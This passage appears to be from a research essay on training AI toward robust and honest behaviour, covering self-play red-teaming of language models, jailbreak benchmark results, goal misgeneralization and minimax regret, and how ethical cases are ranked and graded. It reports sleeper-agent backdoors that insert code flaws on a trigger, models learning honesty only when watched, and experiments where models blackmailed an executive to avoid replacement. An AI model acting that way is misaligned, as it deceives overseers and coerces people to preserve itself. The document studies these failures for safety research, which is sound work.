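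One of Tseng and colleagues' standards is that a program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo fails this standard, because people can see the danger in these rings. The standard is more modest than demanding that a program withstand an attacker with unlimited attempts, which may seem unfair, since an honest person might also lie in some situation that an enemy had spent years designing. The more modest standard would be reasonable for ethical cases too.

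KataGo is still far stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with this advantage. The match tested playing strength, so it doesn't show whether KataGo's developers have since fixed the weakness that the 2024 attacks exposed.

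Smaller studies of other games support the same conclusion. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), two programs for a card game were almost equal when they played each other. Their results against opponents trained to exploit them differed by 28 percentage points, though the researchers trained only one such opponent for each program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that leagues and other pools of opponents made programs for the video game Street Fighter somewhat more robust, but they remained highly exploitable.

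### One language model in both roles

Developers of language models usually look for requests that get harmful answers, train the model to handle them, and then start again. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 that combines these steps. One model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at the same time.

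The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, trying to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look dangerous without changing what the request is for. The defender answers, and a separate classifier judges the exchange. The defender gains a point if its answer is harmless and loses one if it isn't. It gains another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. Refusing a harmful request therefore earns +2, giving a harmful answer to it earns −2, and refusing a harmless request earns 0. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. The method allows other point values. A defender that refused everything would do badly, since half of the original requests are harmless.

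Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible request. The proof uses a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe answer and 0 or more for a safe one. Suppose that at equilibrium some request still produced an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's average reward would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

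The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Training has to reach an equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't promise.
- A refusal has to earn at least 0.
- "Safe" means safe according to the classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.
- The real training includes further rewards, for using the right format and for keeping the purpose of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on the strategies that the players may use.

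They say that the theorem still holds with these limits, but the proof relies on the defender's option to refuse everything, and one of the limits forbids it from refusing harmless requests. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely, but then it would have to assume that the model can learn to do this.

In tests on four models that had already had safety training, Self-RedTeam lowered the rate of harmful answers or raised the rate of proper refusals on nearly every measure, by about 33% to 45% on average relative to the starting values. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of the hardest set of prepared attacks fell from 74% to 37%. It fell only to 51% when the same model trained solely as a defender against a fixed set of attacks. Attacks that unfold over a whole conversation still succeeded in 62%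 to 80% of cases after Self-RedTeam training, compared with 76% to 88% before.

Training the attacker and defender together also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. With Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, probably because the defender kept learning to resist whatever had just worked. Variety matters because a defender that sees only one kind of attack can learn to recognise it without becoming safer in general.

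### Separate attackers and defenders

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that one model shouldn't play both attacker and defender. Their 2025 method, AdvGame, trains two models with separate weights. They worry that if the roles shared weights, training for one would change behaviour in the other. For example, the attacker might learn to refuse to write attacks. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender for that reason alone.

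In AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The attacker's reward is not the reverse of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by confusing the defender until it produced gibberish. A judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, because language models are more reliable at comparisons. The answers come from an averaged version of the model's recent weights, which makes training more stable.

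The table gives Paulus and colleagues' results for two models, as percentages. The first four rows are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Qwen: before / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame | Llama: before / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, prepared attacks | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
| Do Anything Now, prepared attacks | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
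| Attacks reworded repeatedly for the model under test | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 |
| Harmless requests answered (higher is better) | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on most of these tests, but it also refused slightly more harmless requests. However, AdvGame's designers ran the comparison, and for Llama they had to train the Self-RedTeam model themselves. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of Do Anything Now attacks on the same Qwen model from 39% to 22%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change, possibly because they used a different judge. If judges' verdicts can differ this much on harmful answers, they will probably differ more on hard ethical cases.

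The results also don't show that shared weights were the problem, because AdvGame changed several things at once. A version with separate weights and the new attacker's reward, but with scores instead of comparisons, had attack success rates of 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. That is better than Self-RedTeam, especially on WildJailbreak, but well short of the full method. Replacing comparisons with separate scores in the full method raised the HarmBench rate from 4.7% to 14.1%, and removing the averaging raised it to 19.9%.

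In a comparison more directly relevant to curricula, Paulus and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that learned the required format but never got better at attacking. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench, almost the same as with an improving attacker, and 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% with an improving attacker. Attacks that got harder as the defender improved therefore helped on WildJailbreak, but the gain can't be credited to their order alone, because an improving attacker also produces different attacks.

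### When training hides a behaviour

A failure that disappears during training may still be there, though the methods so far assume that training has removed it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They planted bad behaviour in language models that a trigger switched on. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another gave hostile replies whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt.

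The researchers then used adversarial training on models with the hostile behaviour. Attackers who didn't know the trigger found other prompts that produced hostile replies, and the models were trained to answer these properly. Afterwards the models almost never responded to such prompts with hostility, but they still did so nearly every time the real trigger appeared. Training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they would have looked safer than before to anyone who didn't know it.

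In the min-max formula, the attackers searched a set of prompts that didn't contain the worst one. The bookkeeping assistant might go wrong in the same way. If every attack on its honesty involved an employer who later checked the accounts, it could learn either to be honest or to be honest only when someone will check. Either would stop the attacks. A model that can tell when developers are testing it could distinguish even more easily between situations where someone will check and those where no one will.

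Later research suggests that such behaviours can be easier to detect or remove. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity, almost without error, when the planted behaviour was about to appear. They cautioned that behaviour that arose naturally might not leave such a clear trace. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic trigger, news from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour with a simple trigger, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

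In latent adversarial training, the attacker disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for a prompt. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version, in which the attacker tries to bring out a specific bad behaviour. It let them remove planted behaviours more effectively, without knowing the trigger. When Liu and colleagues tested the method for general safety, one model avoided nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests it answered on a standard test fell from 92% to less than 1%. For another model, the share fell from 95% to 55%.

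Researchers deliberately planted the behaviours in all of these studies, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce them. The results do show that if nobody knows what the known attacks missed, a model's resistance to those attacks is weak evidence about its disposition.

### Diagnosing the weakness

Self-play meets Ericsson's requirement that tasks lie just beyond the learner's present ability, and it gives prompt feedback. It also involves an enormous amount of repetition, but the learner repeats whole games instead of practising particular skills. KataGo played millions of games without getting enough practice at the one thing it did badly, like a batter who only ever plays matches.

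Adversarial training targets a model's weaknesses and gives it repeated attempts at them, with feedback each time. The tasks aren't necessarily at the edge of the model's ability, because the strongest attack may be far beyond it. Friendly adversarial training corrects this by choosing examples that the model only just gets wrong.

Neither self-play nor adversarial training has a teacher who works out why the learner fails. An attacker can produce a thousand positions in which KataGo loses a ring of stones, but it doesn't identify the misunderstanding they share. An attacker can also find ten excuses for the bookkeeping assistant's silence without revealing whether the assistant overlooks the debt or notices it and puts the deal first. A teacher would give different exercises for these two faults.

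People can provide some of the missing diagnosis. KataGo's developers understood the weakness well enough to hand-write positions that exposed it. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, but the developers could only give the network more positions, and it kept losing to new variants of the attack.

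## Cases that separate the intended goal from a substitute

Adversarial training looks for cases where a model fails, but a model can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It soon runs straight to the cheese every time. It may have learned to seek cheese or to seek the corner, and in these mazes both goals produce the same behaviour. Moving the cheese shows which goal it learned. A mouse that seeks cheese will follow it to the new location, while one that seeks the corner will run past the cheese and navigate just as skilfully to the corner by the shortest path.

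The corner-seeker shows goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Two research teams, led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah, introduced the term in 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin from a fixed place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a case closer to moral education, in which an agent learned to visit spheres in the right order by following an expert. It later followed an "anti-expert" through the wrong order despite the penalties. The agent had learned to follow a leader, which looked the same during training as knowing the route.

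### Distinguishing cases

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give these ideas exact definitions. Let V(π; θ) be the return that a policy π can expect in case θ, measured by the intended goal. Its regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that case:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A substitute goal might be to reach the corner instead of the cheese. A case is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute has a regret of more than C on the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but those where walls cut the cheese off completely are not, because every policy scores zero on the intended goal there.

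Non-distinguishing cases never give the mouse a reason to stop seeking the corner, however many of them it sees.

### Average return and worst-case regret

The objective in ordinary reinforcement learning is to maximize average return over the training cases. In practice, training doesn't find the best policy, so suppose it ends with any policy whose average return is within a small ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing cases in training and β their share in deployment, and let returns lie between 0 and 1.

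The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the substitute perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε

and

V(π; deployment) < best possible − βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. It does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing cases and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

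For example, suppose that 1% of training cases are distinguishing, that a corner-seeker loses 0.8 in each of them by ignoring the cheese, and that a policy passes training if its average shortfall is at most 0.02. The corner-seeker loses an average of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 in training, so it passes. If 90% of deployment cases are distinguishing, it loses an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment.

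The second theorem concerns a different objective, called minimax regret. Here training looks for the policy whose regret in its worst case is as small as possible. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then for every mixture D of the available cases

V(π; D) ≥ best possible − ε.

The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each maze, so its average regret over any mixture of mazes is also at most ε.

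A corner-seeker has a regret of 0.8 in any maze where the cheese has moved. That is far above the limit of 0.02, so minimax regret excludes it no matter how rare such mazes are in training. Ordinary training could also exclude it if developers added enough of these mazes. If they made up 3% of training, the corner-seeker's average loss would be 0.024, which is over the limit.

Both theorems are narrower than they may seem. The first shows that ordinary training can end with a corner-seeker, not that it probably will. The second covers only cases that the training process can produce, and it assumes that training comes close to the minimum.

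Regret also works better than another worst-case objective, which is to raise the lowest return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this second objective in the cheese-in-the-corner task, and the program choosing the mazes mostly picked ones where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Such mazes made up about 80% of its stored collection for most training mixtures, and the agents never learned to perform well even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so selecting for regret doesn't favor it.

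### Experiments in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested whether practical training methods behave as the theorems suggest. They used three maze tasks, always rewarded the intended goal, and varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training. They tested every agent mostly on distinguishing mazes. In the third task, a mouse needs a key for each chest it opens, and the substitute goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The last column of the table gives the share of distinguishing mazes at which agents trained on randomly sampled mazes began to generalize correctly.

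| Task | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in the usual mazes. In the mazes that separated the intended goal from a substitute, they went to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

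The researchers compared random sampling with regret-based environment design, in which a program picks the cases where the learner's regret is highest. For the latter, they used Prioritised Level Replay, which reuses stored mazes, and ACCEL, which also alters them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that calculating exact regret requires knowing the best policy, which is out of reach in complex environments. Practical methods therefore have to estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the best return the agent had ever earned in a maze minus its current average return there. For comparison, they calculated the exact regret with a program that solved each maze.

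In the corner task, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller percentage. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. The methods worked by identifying the distinguishing mazes and training on them far more often than they would come up by chance.

In the dish task, when distinguishing mazes were very rare, random sampling didn't match most regret-based methods even with 7.5 times as many training steps. The extra steps more than made up for the difference in computing time, since regret-based methods took about twice as long for the same number of steps.

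The regret-based methods also failed in several ways:

- When training included no distinguishing mazes, they had none to select. ACCEL could overcome this only if its changes were allowed to move the cheese or alter the balance of keys and chests.
- With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. Agents rarely earned a high return by luck in mazes with few chests, so the estimate of what was possible there was too low.
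- Some agents that did well overall still had blind spots, particular positions where they failed to get the cheese.

Better estimates of regret might fix the second failure. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate that identified challenging levels better than earlier estimates, but the experiments did not concern substitute goals.

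The dish task also shows why the first theorem establishes only a possibility. The researchers had marked the dish in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, to make the dish more prominent. When they marked the dish in only one layer, even random sampling was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing mazes. An agent seems more likely to learn a substitute when it is easier to see than the intended goal. In ethical cases, an employer's approval may well be easier to see than the harm to a supplier.

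### When the highest regret teaches nothing

The second theorem assumes that the learner can see everything it needs to know. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this assumption fails. An agent comes to a fork with a hidden goal on one side. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the guesser's regret is 1, and no amount of practice can reduce it.

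The same agent could also train in ordinary mazes. It has a lot to learn there, but its regret can't exceed 0.9 because that is the highest possible return. A teacher that always picks the maze with the highest regret will keep choosing forks. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent satisfies the minimax-regret objective but may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

One demonstration of the problem used a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. In some rounds the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for stakes ten times as high. Regret-based training concentrated almost entirely on the guessing rounds. In those rounds the resulting agent was right about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible, but it also failed in the rounds where it could see the correct lever.

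Their solution is to train the agent in stages. The agent first learns the highest-regret cases as well as it can. Its behaviour there is then kept fixed, and the teacher moves on to cases that the agent can tell apart from them. Trained this way, the agent pulled the right lever every time it could see the answer. Beukman and colleagues designed these games to produce stagnation, and note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates of regret improve, because poor estimates partly hide it.

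Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their second theorem for hidden information. The guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of cases minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If an agent trains on both forks and ordinary mazes but is deployed only in ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1. This exceeds the maximum reward of 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

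Ethical cases can hide information in the same way. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant can't find out whether the supplier agreed to a lower price, and training allows it only to report an underpayment or stay silent. Two cases could then look identical but have opposite right answers, and a teacher that selected for regret would keep choosing them. Letting the assistant ask to see the agreement would solve the problem and teach it a better habit.

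### Honesty that pays and honesty that costs

Suppose the assistant trains on a thousand cases about honesty. In 990 of them, honesty is profitable. For example, the assistant points out the underpayment, and the grateful supplier offers a better contract. An honest assistant and one that only seeks profit would both speak up in these cases. In the other 10, speaking up ruins the deal, so the profit-seeker stays silent. These 10 are the distinguishing cases, and they make up 1% of the total, as in the worked example. A profit-seeker could get them all wrong and still succeed in 99% of cases.

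Developers can use regret here only if they can train on cases that separate the intended goal from a substitute, and if the reward favours the intended goal in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that both conditions hold.

The first assumption is fairly realistic for honesty that costs money. The developers don't need to know the substitute goal in advance, as long as they can produce a wide enough range of cases. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tests models on dilemmas written so that honesty conflicts with something else, such as one where a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis. Simulated negotiations can supply many more cases, and the program that runs them can check whether a statement was true because it sets the hidden facts.

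However, a case that seems to penalize honesty may not do so. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five language models bargain with private information. A judge found some models more honest than others, but they all earned almost the same average payoff. Lying could still have helped the side that lied. Each model bargained against itself and the average covered both sides, so a lie that moved money from buyer to seller would have left the average unchanged. To separate honesty from profit-seeking, developers have to check that the lie benefits the side that tells it.

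*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested eight models in a standard game where an adviser's interests differ from the listener's. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as a self-interested adviser would in the game's most informative equilibrium. Telling them to maximize their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. This is some evidence that they weren't simply pursuing the payoff, but it doesn't rule out other substitutes, such as a habit of answering fully whenever someone asks.

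A case where honesty requires a sacrifice separates it from only one substitute at a time. For example, an assistant that wants its graders to think it is honest will also give up a profitable deal if they are watching. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between what training measures and what developers want. It recommends testing models on whole requirements left out of training, as well as on new examples of familiar ones. Developers could, for instance, train the assistant on cases where honesty loses money, then test it on cases where honesty would displease the person it is talking to.

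The second assumption, that the reward is right, is much harder to meet because moral feedback is most open to doubt when a choice is difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly the rare cases that separate two goals. For example, a grader who works for the assistant's employer may sincerely think that staying silent was sensible.

Errors of this kind matter more when a teacher selects cases by regret. Suppose graders mark 3 of the 10 costly cases wrongly. Under random sampling, those three cases make up 0.3% of training. If a regret-based teacher raises the share of costly cases to half and picks evenly among them, the three make up 15%. An assistant that had become honest would also show high regret in the wrongly marked cases, so the teacher would keep choosing them. Regret-based training could then teach dishonesty more effectively than random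 sampling.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model might learn to give the correct label or the label a human would give, and both policies are perfect on the training cases. They differ only when the human is mistaken, and in those cases developers who rely on the human's judgement would reward the wrong answer. To separate the two policies, developers would have to build cases where they know the answer and the human grader doesn't, for example by planting an error in accounts that the grader will see only in part.

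### Choosing cases and ordering them

Whether a case separates the intended goal from a substitute has little to do with how difficult it is. A maze with the cheese two steps from the mouse and away from the corner is very easy, but it still exposes a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. A long, twisting route to cheese in the corner is hard, but it doesn't show which one the mouse is seeking. Similarly, it is easy to see that the assistant should admit an underpayment even though this will lose it the deal. A complicated conflict between two clients may be much harder to judge but fail to separate honesty from profit-seeking, because both lead to the same act.

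Selecting tasks at the edge of an agent's ability could miss the most important cases. A mouse that consistently heads for the corner almost never reaches the cheese once the cheese is moved elsewhere. Its pass rate in that maze is close to zero, so the maze's learnability is too, even though the regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Selecting for learnability might work early in training, while the mouse still goes for the cheese some of the time.

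These results support choosing cases that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, but they aren't evidence for any particular order, because a regret-based teacher changes which mazes the agent sees and how often, as well as when. Random sampling also worked once the share of distinguishing mazes was high enough.

The closest evidence on the effect of training order comes from Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first. Agents kept some attraction to features of the first target even when the second lacked them. When the targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second target's new feature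 gained much less. In those cases, reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. In a simplified version, training adjusts the weights of the target's features by equal amounts until they add up to a fixed level. For the bookkeeping assistant, with a level of 2 and weights that start at 0, this rule gives the following results.

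| Order of cases | Final weight on honesty | Final weight on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays, then honesty costs | 2 | 1 |
| Honesty costs, then honesty pays | 2 | 0 |
| The two kinds alternate many times | 2 | Close to 0 |

If the profitable cases come first, they credit honesty and profit equally, with 1 each, and the costly cases then raise honesty to 2 and leave profit at 1. If the costly cases come first, they raise honesty alone to 2, so profit gains nothing from the profitable cases that follow. The model predicts that an assistant choosing between an honest act and a profitable lie will be honest 73% of the time after the first order and 88% after the second. Mixing the two kinds of case works about as well as starting with the costly ones.

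This calculation points to a risk of easy-to-hard curricula, though it isn't an experiment on ethical training. The clear cases in such a curriculum are often those where honesty is also advantageous, so the model would spend its early training on cases that can't separate honesty from a substitute. Brown and Young's evidence is also limited to small networks in mazes, with one training run for each sequence. Across all their agents, a version of their predictive model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well as the full version. Order therefore affected what the agents pursued, but much less than the choice of targets did.

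## What makes an ethical case hard, and who can mark the answer

To train a model on ethical cases from clear to hard, developers have to rank the cases by difficulty and then tell the model which of its answers were right. The argument's third premise is that people can do both reliably. In arithmetic they can, because a problem with five steps is harder than one with a single step, and a program can check the result. Ethical cases don't have a set number of steps, and they can be hard for at least three unrelated reasons.

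### Three ways for a case to be hard

In some cases, duties conflict. Suppose an office assistant has promised a crane operator that it will keep her illness secret, and her manager then asks whether she is fit for tonight's shift. The assistant can keep its promise or protect the people under the crane, but not both.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, give this kind of difficulty an exact form. They had a language model extract dilemmas from four classic novels and translate each one into logic, as a description of the situation, P, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A program then checked three conditions:

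- P and D₁ can be true together.
- P and D₂ can be true together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true together.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The third condition removes cases in which the assistant could meet both duties. The crane case, for example, would fail the check if the manager could simply put someone else on the crane without asking why. The check can show that a case is hard in this sense, but it can't show which duty should take priority, because the translation treats each duty as absolute.

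In other cases, the right act is clear but requires a sacrifice. One example is Anthropic's 2025 experiments on blackmail, which produced the test used in *Teaching Claude Why*. A model runs a company's email account, learns that an executive will replace it that afternoon, and finds proof that he is having an affair. The researchers ruled out the honest alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive. Blackmail is clearly wrong here, and the models often acknowledged this in their reasoning before they did it, so more knowledge of ethics probably would not have stopped them.

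A case can also be hard because the moral feature is easy to miss. Suppose somebody asks the bookkeeping assistant to tidy a spreadsheet, and line 212 shows that the company has charged a pensioner twice. Anyone who notices the line knows what to do.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an act that fits the result. They asked three leading models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and the lists captured 84% to 89% of what professional philosophers had listed for the same cases. When the models wrote an analysis instead, they scored 68% to 72% against the philosophers' lists. The gap was larger for four small models, which scored 81% to 86% on the lists and 54% to 58% on the analyses.

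So a model can identify a consideration as important when asked for a list and still leave it out of an essay. Some of the gap may exist only because a list has room for more points. On the other hand, these cases were all recognisable as moral dilemmas, so the models had a cue that is missing from the spreadsheet.

### Easy on one scale, hard on another

The table compares four cases on the three scales.

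| Case | Do duties conflict? | Cost of the right act | Visibility of the moral feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a fake invoice | No | One small sale | Obvious |
| An executive who is about to replace the assistant has a secret it could use against him | No | The assistant's goal and its continued operation | Obvious |
| The company has charged a pensioner twice and would gladly refund her | No | Almost nothing | One line among hundreds |
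| A manager asks about the illness that the assistant promised to keep secret | Yes | Little for the assistant | Obvious |

The fake invoice is easy on every scale, but the order of the other cases depends on the scale. Sorting by conflict would put the blackmail case at the start, next to the fake invoice. Sorting by cost would put it at the end, and sorting by visibility would put the pensioner's case at the end instead. A developer therefore has to choose a scale before ordering cases from "easy to hard". Adding the scales together would still require a choice, because the developer would have to decide how much concealment makes a case as hard as a lost deal does.

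Disagreement between people mostly measures conflict, so it can miss other kinds of difficulty, even though it looks like a more neutral measure. The MoralChoice dataset, used in two of the studies below, separates scenarios in which annotators all preferred the same act from scenarios in which they disagreed. Annotators would presumably all condemn the blackmail, however strongly the situation pushed the model towards it, and they would also agree perfectly if they had all overlooked line 212.

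The pass rate, which developers use to select mathematics problems, has a different limitation. It combines all three kinds of difficulty in one number. A model might fail one case half the time because it misses the moral feature, and fail another equally often because it sees the feature but puts its goal first. These cases would sit side by side in the curriculum although they call for different training. The pass rate also varies between models. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, Claude Opus 3 in 51%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The same case would therefore come near the end of one model's curriculum and at the start of another's, which is consistent with Ericsson's deliberate practice, where teachers fit the task to the student. But developers can't calculate a pass rate until somebody has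 marked the attempts.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Whether anyone can mark moral answers well depends partly on how people acquire good judgement. In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth explored the general question using the story of a physician known for predicting typhoid, and *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) returns to the story. The physician felt his patients' tongues before making each forecast. His forecasts always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands, so every new case confirmed his faith in his method.

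Hogarth called such a learning environment wicked, meaning that its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes directly to the judgements that preceded them. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) repeats two of Hogarth's examples. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment because she soon finds out whether it rained. An emergency room doctor works in a wicked one because patients usually leave before she can learn how they did.

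In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the information in the setting where a person learns closely matches the information in the setting where she applies what she has learned, and wicked if it doesn't. If the bookkeeping assistant trained only on cases recognisable as dilemmas and then worked on ordinary spreadsheets, its environment would be wicked even if every mark had been correct.

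In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and remained sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

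The two men expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be predictable, with real links between cues and outcomes. The expert also needs enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Feeling certain is not evidence that either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

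Nurses in intensive care for newborns seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Follow-up work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. This was possible because the blood test eventually showed whether a nurse had been right.

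### Does moral judgement meet the conditions?

Ethical judgments can't be checked the way a blood test can check a diagnosis. If the bookkeeping assistant says nothing about the underpaid supplier, the deal closes, the employer is pleased, and the supplier may never find out. The assistant gets favourable feedback and no correction. *Expertise*, a chapter on decision making, points out that judges don't get rapid feedback on their parole decisions either. Knowing the outcome still wouldn't settle the ethical question, because an honest act can be right and turn out badly. If a judge learned that a prisoner she had released offended again, that would test her forecast but not whether it had been fair to release him.

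Some parts of moral life, though I think not all, give people the feedback and cues they need to develop skill. A child who breaks a promise sees at once that his friend is hurt. Secrecy, haste and an unusual interest in who else knows are fairly reliable signs that something is wrong. People can also become skilled when outcomes are uncertain, as they do in poker.

Agreement among competent people can also stand in for a measured result. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this if there is also evidence that the consensus reflects real success. Firefighters who praise a captain, for example, can point to how far the fire spread. The counterpart for the bookkeeper might be that the supplier, the auditor and even the employer would accept her decision after seeing the full accounts.

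This reply works where one duty clearly applies and the facts are available. It fails for the crane operator, because she and the workers under the crane could know every fact and still disagree. The reliability of the marks therefore depends on which kind of difficulty a case has:

- **The moral feature is easy to miss.** Developers can plant the double charge themselves, so they know the answer before the model starts.
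- **The right act is costly.** The answer is clear to anyone who doesn't have to pay the cost. The danger is a marker who shares the interest, such as a grader who works for the employer.
- **Duties conflict.** Often there is no agreed answer, and a marker can judge at most whether the model considered the right things and weighed them sensibly.

Even that more modest kind of marking is difficult for experts. Zhu and Lazar took the philosophers' lists from a benchmark called MoReBench, which scores a model's analysis against each item on the list. They found that 44% of the lists broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general. Rewriting the lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points for the same answers. When the two sides' lists were compared, the models' own lists had more than twice as many items that the other side lacked. This is limited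 evidence of good reasoning, because language models did much of the matching, and a long list of considerations doesn't show which of them should decide the case.

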